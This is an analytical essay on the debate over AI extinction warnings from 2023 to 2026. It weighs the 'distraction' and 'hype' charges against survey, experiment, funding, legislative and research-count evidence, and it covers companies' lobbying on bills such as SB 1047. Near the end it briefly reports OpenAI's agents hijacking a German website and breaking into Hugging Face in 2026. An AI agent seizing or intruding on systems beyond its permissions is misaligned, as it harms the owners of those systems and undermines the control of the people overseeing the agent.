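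The technologist replied that extinction is permanent, while a society can recover from inequality or concentrated power. He also thought the risk was urgent, because Hassabis expected AGI within a decade and the problem might be the hardest people had ever faced.

No later event could settle how to weigh a certain harm to some people against a small chance of everyone dying, because that is a moral question. The reply does not address Whittaker's point that present harms can be existential for the people who suffer them. Its argument about urgency is stronger. How soon we should start on a problem depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the disaster would come, so a danger 15 years away is urgent if the remedy takes 20 years. Hendrycks made a similar point with pandemics, which most people had ignored before COVID-19.

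The essay's practical advice was more conciliatory than its opening. The authors wanted extreme future risks to be "part of that conversation" without dominating it. They recommended institutions that would reduce today's risks and be ready for new ones, and precautions against dangers that had not yet appeared. They wanted a larger role for groups missing from the list of signatories, many of which had warned of large-scale risks from AI for years but received less attention. They also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere supported creating "god-like AI". This is probably the best question in the essay, and many people who feared extinction would have welcomed a vote on it.

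### Whittaker, DAIR and other critics

Whittaker made the point about data centres more bluntly. Speaking of the executives, she told Fast Company that "we'll know it isn't just theater when they quit their jobs", unplug the data centres and act to stop AI development. She compared them to an American president who puts out a statement asking someone to please issue an executive order. Earlier in May she had said that people could always unplug the servers if AI became dangerous, and she now observed that some of the few people with that power were asking others to act.

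Her comparison fits Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, but most signatories did not run data centres. Hinton had just quit his job at Google, and the company kept developing AI. Her test is also demanding, because someone who sincerely feared AI might stay at a company hoping to make it more careful, and would look the same from outside as someone who was pretending.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thought that if AI did threaten humanity, it would do so by speeding up the existing trends of inequality, unreliable information and the exploitation of natural resources. He worried that talk of distant dangers would give companies cover to keep developing AI rapidly.

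Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute DAIR, used the sharpest language, calling the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Baker said it distracted the public and regulators from harms such as exploited labour, stolen data and resource use that worsens climate change. DAIR also recirculated its reply to the pause letter, although the new statement contained almost none of the text the reply had criticised.

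Douglas Rushkoff, who writes about media and technology, compared the signatories to people who shout "hold me back!" before a fight they do not intend to have. Yet he also wrote in an email to the magazine, "They mean well. Most of them." It is hard to see how most of them could be both bluffing and well-meaning, unless he meant that only the executives were bluffing.

According to Popular Science, Hendrycks thought it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. The Center for AI Safety had also written in its press release that it was crucial to address the harm people were already suffering. But the immediate risks Hendrycks listed there were malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment. He did not mention discrimination or the treatment of workers, the same omissions that had angered AI ethics researchers in March. Neither Baker nor Whittaker offered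 evidence that week that the statement had drawn attention away from such harms.

### The statement from the fairness conference

In June, AI ethics researchers published their own collective statement. It came from the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), where "Stochastic Parrots" had appeared two years earlier. The conference's executive committee, which included Lazar, signed the statement, and more than 250 others eventually did too, including Gebru, Buolamwini, Raji and Narayanan. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* highlighted two signatories who had advised the Biden administration on AI, Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian.

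In a single paragraph, the signatories welcomed the growing calls for AI that protects the public interest and fundamental rights. They wrote that their research had long anticipated harm from systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", from biased algorithms that deny people life-saving healthcare to language models that worsen manipulation and misinformation. It also showed how to design, audit or resist such systems. "We already have tools to help build a safer technological future," they wrote, and called on policymakers to use them fully.

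The researchers did not mention extinction or the Center for AI Safety. They had an advantage because they could point to existing methods, such as audits, while the extinction statement pointed to none. But they did not name a law or a regulator, and in that respect their text is nearly as vague as the earlier statement. Both groups had evidently learned that a short, general statement attracts more signatures.

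At least nine people signed both statements, including the computer scientists David Krueger, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Vincent Conitzer, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and Roman Yampolskiy, who has long argued that people may be unable to control advanced AI. They were a small fraction of the several hundred signatories, and most are better known for work on AI safety than on fairness, so the overlap is mainly evidence that some safety researchers were happy to endorse the other group's concerns. Still, a person could consistently agree with both texts. Nelson, who signed only the conference's statement, quoted a working group of hers that thought present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both deserved urgent attention.

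## Summer 2023: the distraction argument

Critics of both open letters had called them a distraction, usually in a sentence or two. Over the summer of 2023 this became one of the main arguments against the extinction warnings. It has three steps:

1. Attention, money, lawmakers' time and researchers' effort are limited.
2. Extinction warnings draw on the same supply of these things as present harms do.
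3. The warnings therefore cost the people whom AI systems already harm.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step, but the second can fail in two ways. Extinction might draw attention away from subjects that have nothing to do with AI. Or alarm about one danger of AI might make people more alert to the others and increase the total attention paid to them. We need evidence to know which of these happens, and most people who took a side in 2023 cited none.

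The answer may also depend on which resource is in short supply, so public attention, funding, law-making and research effort need to be considered separately. For example, a parliament might shelve its bill on biased hiring software even though newspaper readers worry about the problem as much as ever and a foundation keeps paying the researchers who study it.

### Who made the argument

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued in mid-May, two weeks after Hinton's resignation became news, that talk of human extinction distracted the public from present problems. They wanted people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to attend to the present problems experts had warned about for years.

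In June, Meredith Whittaker said that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem that regulation needs to solve. She told the news site Context that the technology industry might gain too much influence over the new rules, and that meaningful regulation would come from pressure by the people most at risk. Deborah Raji complained the same month that a "sci-fi narrative" distracted people from "tractable areas" they could start work on immediately.

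In June, the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors wrote that talk of AI destroying humanity suits the technology companies and hinders regulation of the harm AI is already doing. They concluded that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risks "are not constructive", a passage that Price and Connelly (2023) quote and object to in *Nature and the Machines*. The headline goes further than the argument supports. If attention is scarce, people should divide it better, but only someone who thinks the danger is negligible has a reason to stop talking about it altogether.

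Joy Buolamwini said in October that treating hypothetical existential harms as more important "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She also told Strickland, in *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, that the "x-risk" she worried about was being "excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. Her examples were autonomous weapons and systems that kill people slowly by keeping them from health care, housing and work. Whittaker had used "existential" in much the same way in May.

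Some company executives also made the argument. Aidan Gomez of Cohere called the extinction debate an "absurd use of our time", and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, worried that futuristic predictions would draw attention away from more immediate problems. Their support fits badly with the editors' claim that talk of extinction serves the companies' agenda, though it does not make the argument wrong.

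### The Noema essay

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, made the fullest case for the distraction argument in Noema magazine in July 2023. Three of its four authors were academics in Montreal, and the fourth was a vice president at Google.

The essay explains how attention might narrow, which most people who made the argument did not do. People "take cues from each other about what to attend to", so once enough of them are discussing extinction, others join in. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and funders and academics also have to choose among problems. The essay compares extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which could also be catastrophic. We spend much less on deflecting asteroids than on clean energy because a strike is improbable.

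Richards and his co-authors also argued that giving priority to extinction may make it harder to deal with known harms. "The converse is not true," they added. One of their examples is a ban on releasing AI models openly. This would make sense if a model might escape human control, but it could make models harder for outsiders to inspect and help a few companies dominate the market. Another is requiring researchers to fill in questionnaires on how their work might contribute to extinction, which could keep them from asking whether their models reinforce social biases.

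The ban on open models is a good example of a conflict between remedies, but that conflict would remain even if everyone had unlimited time to think about both dangers. Whether remedies conflict has to be argued case by case, since other rules serve both purposes. The authors thought everyone could agree, for example, to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

They also accepted that extinction was possible, believed that most people who raised the alarm were sincere, and supported some research on the subject. They granted that discussing extinction draws the attention of policymakers and the public to AI safety, though they worried that using such an emotive issue might backfire. This last concession weakens their case, because the warnings might then help people who work on present harms.

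Their argument depends largely on their belief that extinction by a rogue AI is "extremely unlikely". They compared the case for prioritizing this risk to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God, however improbable God is. By the same reasoning, an infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so extinction outranks every other problem.

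This is a good objection to anyone who reasons that way, but most people who took the warnings seriously didn't need to. In a survey cited in Hoes and Gilardi's later study of the distraction argument, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as human extinction at 5%. At that probability, the expected number of deaths is enormous even counting only people now alive, without assuming infinite harm.

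If that figure is roughly right, attention to extinction isn't a distraction, even if it leaves less for other things, just as a fire alarm isn't a distraction when it takes people away from their work. Calling something a distraction assumes that it deserves less attention than it gets, so the argument adds to the case for ignoring the risk only if someone has already shown that the risk is small.

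### The reply that the two concerns help each other

In August, Brauner and Chan, two doctoral students in AI, argued in the TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* for discussing both kinds of risk, because work on today's problems could help prevent extinction. The two fields share some problems, such as models whose workings nobody can follow and the difficulty of keeping people in charge of them. Richards and colleagues also agreed that research on detecting manipulation by AI would be useful now, whatever happens later.

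But Brauner and Chan's point is compatible with the asymmetry claimed in Noema. It gives people who fear extinction a reason to support work on present harms, but AI ethics researchers would have a reason to welcome the extinction warnings only if those warnings also helped the work on present harms.

Others pointed to environmentalism, where campaigners who warn of climate catastrophe rarely hear that they are distracting people from overfishing or habitat loss. The comparison is suggestive at best. Almost everyone who cares about overfishing also accepts that climate change is a serious danger, and so has less reason to resent the attention it gets, whereas many AI ethics researchers did not accept that extinction was a serious danger.

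### Public attention

In December 2023 an AI governance analyst complained that nobody on either side seemed to have looked at the evidence, and collected some himself. He disclosed that he was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. He looked at search interest, Twitter followers, grants, policy and the environmental comparison, and described each as weak evidence on its own.

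His Google search data began in January 2022 and covered four subjects, including copyright and algorithmic bias, as well as five AI ethics researchers and five organisations. Searches for 11 of these 14 topics were higher after warnings of extinction became news than between ChatGPT's release and the spring.

That alone means little, because ChatGPT had made almost everything about AI more popular. The analyst therefore used a simple causal model in which general interest in AI affects both how many people search for extinction risk and how many search for, say, Timnit Gebru. Interest in extinction risk may also affect interest in Gebru. Holding general interest fixed should isolate that last effect, provided that nothing else influences both kinds of search.

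For ten of the 14 topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Interest in extinction seemed to raise searches for Emily Bender by 0.4 standard deviations, and for Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, by 0.3. It seemed to lower searches for copyright by 0.3 and for "AI ethics" by 0.1. These effects are fairly small. A rise of 0.3 would move a topic from an average week to one busier than 62% of weeks.

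The analyst found that interest in present harms had not suffered, and named copyright as the only possible exception. But his 95% interval for "AI ethics" (−0.24 to −0.02) also lies entirely below zero.

He admitted that his model was not accurate, since other events probably affected both kinds of search. It might also easily miss a harmful effect, because it barely detected one that almost certainly exists. Interest in extinction ought to lead people to search for Eliezer Yudkowsky, but the model put this effect at only 0.1, and at −0.1 for the safety researcher Paul Christiano.

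AI ethics researchers seem to have gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring of 2023 than before, and Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender each had a sudden jump. The dispute may have helped them, because journalists who reported the extinction warnings needed critics to quote.

Experiments can avoid the problem of hidden causes because researchers decide at random who reads what. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments they ran online between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans for the first study, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance so they could not decide afterwards which results to present as predictions.

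Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks from AI, a second group read five about immediate risks, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant the impact would be. These were the effects of the existential headlines:

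| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
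| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. Anyone who tests many hypotheses will get some low values by luck, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upwards.

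Most of the results go against the distraction argument. The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe and, in Study 1, immediate harm as well. The exception is in Study 2, where participants seemed to consider immediate harms less important after reading about catastrophe, a fall of 0.42 points that missed statistical significance by 0.001.

Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. It was the better test because it was larger and its participants rated all the statements, whereas those in Study 2 rated only one of each kind. A rough margin of error calculated from Study 3's P value runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 looks unlikely. The result in Study 2 was probably a fluke, though the different way of asking may have contributed.

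Participants in Study 3 rated the impact of existential risks, if they occurred, about the same as the impact of immediate ones. People probably don't think a catastrophe for humanity would matter no more than biased software, so the participants may not have understood the question as the researchers intended.

The article's title slightly overstates its findings. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction after showing five headlines to people who had already lived through a year of such warnings. Participants could also give every danger a ten, whereas an editor has only one front page and a legislature has limited sitting days. The experiments provide very little evidence about what legislators or funders do with their time and money.

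Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, did make people choose between messages about AI risks. They want the public to demand rules against these risks, including extinction, so they had no obvious motive to find that extinction makes a weak message. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling.

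Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last. According to the abstract, they came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues also noted that few people had ever searched for "AI extinction", even after the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

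A message that persuades people so little is unlikely to have displaced more persuasive ones. But the test measured persuasion, and a story can fill the news without persuading anyone to act. The result may also be out of date, because it came almost a year before the online panic of September 2026 over AI researchers' own estimates of the odds of catastrophe. Inequality, the theme closest to what AI ethics researchers study, also did poorly in the test.

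Extinction warnings probably did not make the public care less about present harms. They may still have displaced other AI stories in the news, but we cannot determine that from search data or surveys.

### Funding

The analyst's figures on grants come from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of AI ethics organisations. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. The previous grant, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount almost quadrupled. Gebru's institute, DAIR, received $1.1 million over two years from Ford that August, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, but did not say over how many years.

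The analyst acknowledged that foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so money awarded in August may reflect what they thought before the warnings. He also looked at only three recipients, all well known. A small, little-known group might have had a much harder year.

Still, scarce funding supports the argument only if both sides were asking the same donors. Ford and MacArthur funded work on discrimination and labour before 2023 and continued to do so. Much of the money for extinction research came from funders such as Open Philanthropy, which gave it because they feared catastrophe and would presumably not have spent all of it on algorithmic bias otherwise. Governments and universities are more likely to face a direct choice between the two, but the analyst's grant figures do not cover them. There is therefore no good evidence for the claim about funding, and the available evidence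 for 2023 suggests the opposite.

### Law-making

Janet Haven, who heads the research institute Data & Society, made this version of the argument in a statement to the US Senate. She granted that a doomsday situation "is, to be sure, a risk", but wrote that it should not distract Congress from harms that Americans were already suffering. She argued that politicians who tried to prevent nuclear war had clear evidence of what nuclear weapons do, and that no comparable evidence justified giving AI's existential threat "undivided attention". Her point about evidence is fair, but few people had asked for undivided attention, and even the extinction statement puts AI "alongside" other risks.

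Jenna Burrell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever Receding Horizon of the Future*, published by Tech Policy Press, suggests why the warnings might appeal to executives. The European Union's planned law dealt with privacy, copyright and police use of AI. Companies would have to act on these issues immediately, so a speculative future is easier for them to discuss.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October 2023, was the first big American measure after the warnings. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers, which suggests that the warnings had not displaced present harms from law-making. Buolamwini, who had worried that month about losing legislative attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on subjects including deepfakes, workers' rights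 and election interference, though bills are easy to introduce and show little more than what lawmakers were thinking about.

The British government's AI Safety Summit in November fits the argument better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, while the fourth covered democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality together. The organisers said that existing international processes and national laws were better suited to those problems. The analyst, despite his sympathies, counted this as some evidence of crowding out. But the prime minister probably would not have held a summit on biased software if nobody had warned him of extinction.

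The following March, organisations including the American Civil Liberties Union and Mozilla wrote to the US government about its new AI Safety Institute. According to Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024), they expected the institute to "continue to foreground a broad view" of safety and did not want newer concerns to overshadow well-known harms. The word "continue" suggests they did not think this had happened yet.

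Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic who made the distraction argument in March 2023, has since changed his mind. When Hoes and Gilardi's study appeared in April 2025, he wrote, "I was wrong about the distraction argument", and added that he had come to think so more than a year earlier. He no longer believed that distraction had occurred either in what individuals think, which the study tested, or in the coalitions that lobby for laws. He thought the two camps had often benefited from each other since Biden's order, even though they were mostly unwilling to work together.

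A commentator who fears extinction responded by claiming the reverse, that AI ethics was harming AI safety. He thought the association of AI ethics with the word "safety" had made the word toxic to the Trump administration and to many in Congress, who then wouldn't listen to warnings about extinction. If he was right, the Noema essay is also wrong to assert an asymmetry. But he gave no more evidence than most of the critics had in 2023.

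We cannot know what governments would have done without the warnings. Extreme risks took most of the agenda at one summit in 2023, which supports the distraction argument in that case, but the record of that year does not show that lawmakers stopped working on present harms.

### Research effort

AI safety research has grown very fast since 2020, and this growth is the best evidence for any version of the distraction argument. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) worked with Serena Oduro of Data & Society to count papers at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. They used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025, based on their titles and abstracts, into AI safety, AI ethics, the reliability of ordinary systems, and everything else.

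Safety papers increased from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% of all accepted papers to 6.4%. The turning point came between 2023 and 2024, when the number rose from 160 to 580. Ethics papers increased from 318 to 1,213 but stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

So ethics research held its share of a much larger field, with nearly four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, but its share at the seven general conferences fell to 4.2%. It might have grown faster without competition from safety, but counting papers can't show whether it would have.

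It is even less clear that the extinction warnings caused the growth in safety research. Almost three quarters of the safety papers were about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Companies that sell chatbots need such work whether or not anyone fears extinction. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about biological risks, controlling AI systems, detecting when they scheme, or testing them for dangerous capabilities. The count leaves out preprints, workshops and company reports, so there is certainly more research on these subjects. But the count suggests that little of the research at the main conferences was directly about preventing catastrophe. The warnings may therefore have drawn researchers away from present harms, but this is unproven.

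Silva and Oduro focused more on what counts as safety. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race in the title or abstract, six of them only in passing, and none names Black communities. They acknowledge that this is partly a result of their definitions. They told the language model to classify work on social bias as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a problem of highly capable systems. They chose this narrow definition because AI companies use a similar one to decide which dangers require action.

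They therefore also looked at evidence that does not depend on the labels. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers. Several papers found that safety measures themselves, such as toxicity filters or training meant to make models behave well, harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers still presented their findings as ethics research.

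Silva and Oduro attribute the gap to AI safety's intellectual roots, which they trace to eugenics. A count of abstracts cannot test this explanation, because the numbers would be much the same if the two fields had divided the work. Papers on race also increased, from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, about as fast as the rest of ethics research.

But their results support a narrower complaint. If companies and governments increasingly organise their rules and budgets around "safety", and the word excludes discrimination, people can lose protection from discrimination even if researchers study it as much as before. The safety frameworks of most leading developers, which set out when a company must add safeguards or stop, cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no threshold for racial harm. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions: NVIDIA's framework, which covers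 large-scale unlawful discrimination, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory results from ordinary use.

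## The charge that extinction warnings are hype

Many people who called the extinction warnings a distraction also called them hype, meaning that they exaggerated what AI can do. They were making up to three accusations:

- Fear advertises the product, because a machine that could end the world must be powerful.
- Companies that warn of catastrophe are asking for rules that suit them.
- The warnings come from an ideology, such as longtermism, and not from evidence.

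Critics often made these accusations together, but each needs its own evidence. A company could profit from fear and still oppose every proposed law, and a professor with nothing to sell could be driven by ideology.

The first two accusations appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) on the day the extinction statement came out. The newspaper's technology columnist, Brian Merchant, had written in March that for someone in Sam Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". The writer Alex Kantrowitz pointed out that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque, and speculated that its campaign might be linked to executives' calls for regulation. Facebook had once asked for regulation and was then included when lawmakers wrote it. The Center did not immediately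 answer the newspaper's question about its funding.

Kantrowitz had no evidence for his suspicion, and by November he had softened it. In *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* (Kantrowitz, 2023), he allowed that the people who warned of extinction might have reached their conclusions in good faith, but thought that others were exploiting them. He believed that large technology companies benefited and that openly released AI would suffer. This version is more plausible because it does not require hundreds of professors to have knowingly taken part in a marketing plan.

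### Bender and Hanna's article

In August 2023, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at Gebru's institute DAIR, argued against the warnings in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. A revised version ran in the magazine's February 2024 print issue.

They began with harm that AI systems were already causing: wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They also mentioned hate speech and misinformation in languages other than English. They wrote that synthetic text pollutes the supply of information, making trustworthy sources harder to find and harder to trust once found.

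Much of the article is about work. Bender and Hanna argue that software that manages employees helps companies underpay them. Artists go unpaid and gig workers label traumatic material, as Bender had complained in the reply to the pause letter. Employers lay people off and rehire them for less money to correct what AI produces. Bender and Hanna saw the Hollywood strikes of 2023 as a fight over this, because studios wanted permanent rights to an actor's AI replacement for one day's pay.

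None of these harms requires a powerful machine. Someone can lose a job because of a bad program if their manager believes it is a good one. This is why Bender and Hanna treat hype as dangerous in itself, whether it is a promise or a threat.

Bender and Hanna then attacked the research behind the warnings. Too much of it, they wrote, came from corporate laboratories or from academics with disproportionate industry funding. They called many of these publications "junk science", saying that other researchers could not reproduce the work and that its tests did not measure what they were supposed to. Their examples were Microsoft's "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" and OpenAI's technical reports on GPT-4. OpenAI claimed that its systems could solve problems not in their training data, but would not let anyone see the data. Bender and Hanna wrote that "AI doomers" cited such work to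 draw attention to a fantasy of all-powerful machines.

The complaint about secrecy was correct, but a claim that nobody can check is unproven rather than false. Bender and Hanna went further, asserting that language models cannot understand or reason and that anyone who suggested otherwise did so "purely on faith". By then there was some evidence from models with known training data, such as the Othello experiments, which other researchers had examined and extended.

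The "Sparks" paper also matters less to the extinction warnings than the critics implied. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had made their arguments years before GPT-4 existed, about machines much smarter than any in 2023. If "Sparks" is worthless, there is one less reason to think such machines are close, but the arguments that they would be dangerous are unaffected.

Bender and Hanna did not propose a particular law, but they asked policymakers to rely on "solid scholarship that investigates the harms and risks of AI", including social science. They wanted this research to cover the effects of handing official decisions to automated systems, such as the disempowerment of the poor and heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families. Their standard works well for a program that wrongly refuses benefits, since researchers can find the people it has refused, but it is less useful for a disaster that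 has not happened yet. Governments make drug companies look for side effects before patients suffer them, and lawmakers could demand something similar from AI developers. But drug trials follow methods that outsiders can inspect, and Bender and Hanna had good reason to ask for the same in AI research.

### Whether fear sells

An opinion piece in Undark about the extinction statement argued that "doomsaying is great marketing." It also suggested that extinction is a cheap cause for the AI community to adopt, because action against it would consist of vague white papers, workshops led by speculative philosophers and donations to computer science laboratories. Undoing AI's effects on jobs, inequality and the environment would, it suggested, cost far more.

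Extinction warnings work as advertising only if hearing that a product might kill everyone makes customers want it more. An army might react this way, and so might an investor who expects such a powerful technology to make money, but a school or a family seems less likely to. Critics in 2023 offered no sales figures or surveys showing that anyone did, and ChatGPT was already extremely popular before the open letters.

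In their paid advertising, where they choose every word, the companies sell help with ordinary life and do not use this kind of fear. Mother Jones (2026) describes an OpenAI campaign in which someone asks ChatGPT for a recipe that says "I like you, but want to play it cool". In an advertisement for Google's Gemini, a parent wants help with a daughter's letter.

By April 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, regarded frightening talk about AI as a liability. Angelo (2026) reported in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* that Lehane had asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric at a time when they were facing personal attacks.

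A critic could answer that the useful publicity is the kind companies do not pay for. Quanta Magazine (2026) gives an example from GPT-4's "system card", a document in which a developer describes a model's training, failures and safety breaches. The card included an alarming story about the model that Yuval Noah Harari and others have since repeated, but it left out the human prompts and interventions that helped cause the events. No law required OpenAI to publish the card. The magazine suggests that a company might exaggerate how scary its product is because this is "the best advertising money can't buy".

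This is better evidence than most critics had in 2023, because it identifies a specific exaggeration in a company's own document, but the motive is still a guess. OpenAI has also kept quiet about events that would have made more frightening stories. In spring 2026 its AI agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that company officials had known about this for weeks and kept it "under wraps". Perhaps companies welcome stories that make their products seem powerful but not ones that make the companies seem negligent. If so, the marketing charge applies to talk about future machines but not so well to accidents that have already happened.

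The fear of falling behind probably does sell AI. Bender and Hanna (2025) criticized "Big Tech's hype" in their book *The AI Con*, and Hanna described the sales pitch in an interview with KQED. Managers hear that competitors will leave them "in the dust", teachers that they are failing to prepare their students, and workers that everyone will outpace them. Buying an AI product relieves this fear, but it doesn't protect the buyer from extinction.

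Bender was still making the marketing charge in January 2026, when she told National Geographic that companies use the term "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). She also notes in her encyclopedia article that the term itself comes from a grant proposal, which John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote for a 1956 summer project. But Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attributes the field's long history of bold predictions not only to opportunism but also to vague theories and researchers' worldviews.

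The BBC then quoted Bender in an article headlined "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". She called the companies' warnings "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (14 May 2026). She argued that the companies tell people to "look over here" to distract them from environmental destruction and exploited labour. "Unsubstantiated" was a fair description of much of what executives had said in 2023, but it became harder to defend in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

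Even if every executive had warned of extinction purely to make money, the warning could be true. A profit motive is a good reason to discount what executives say about the risk and to ask people who have no AI product to sell. Some of those people, including many of the professors who signed the extinction statement, shared the executives' concern. They may have been wrong, but the marketing charge does not explain why they signed.

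### Whether the companies wanted rules that suited them

*Brainrot* (2026) defines regulatory capture as a process that directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of specific groups. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broader definition by Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any way special interests affect what the state does. Under that definition, nearly all successful lobbying counts as capture, whether a company blocks a law or writes one.

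*Law Proofing the Future* argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Lawmakers who realise how little they know ask experts for advice, and many of those experts work for the companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture can happen without corruption.

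The executives who warned of extinction got access to governments. Altman testified in the Senate two weeks before the extinction statement, and that summer executives met President Biden and made voluntary safety promises, which Bender and Hanna called "toothless". But the White House would probably have invited the makers of ChatGPT anyway. We have to look at how companies responded when lawmakers proposed rules to find out whether they used the warnings to get favourable ones.

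The first serious test came in California in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, applied only to AI systems that cost more than $100 million to develop. Developers would have had to test these systems for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut them down (McKay, *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill*). They would also have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophe and report to the attorney general on their compliance, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. Companies that failed to do so could have faced lawsuits and civil penalties.

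The bill addressed the dangers that Altman had signed a warning about a year earlier. Yet OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose it, as did many other large technology companies, start-ups and investors. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and that America needed a "clear federal framework" instead. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reports that two former OpenAI researchers also criticised the company's position. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

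OpenAI's opposition is hard to reconcile with the view that the company spread fear of extinction to get laws passed against it. It fits a simpler suspicion, that OpenAI liked regulation in general but disliked any particular law that was about to pass. A single national law does have advantages over 50 state ones. But a company that accepted only federal rules was in practice accepting none, because Congress had not passed such a law by 2024 and still had not two years later.

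The companies changed their message in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. Axios (2025) observed that they had moved from "begging for regulation and warning of dangers" to talking confidently about growth and beating China. In March, Lehane (2025) sent the White House OpenAI's proposals for a national AI plan, which open with Trump's words about "America's global dominance". OpenAI also sided with the administration on whether federal law should override state law. It opposed separate state rules and asked Congress to legislate instead, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

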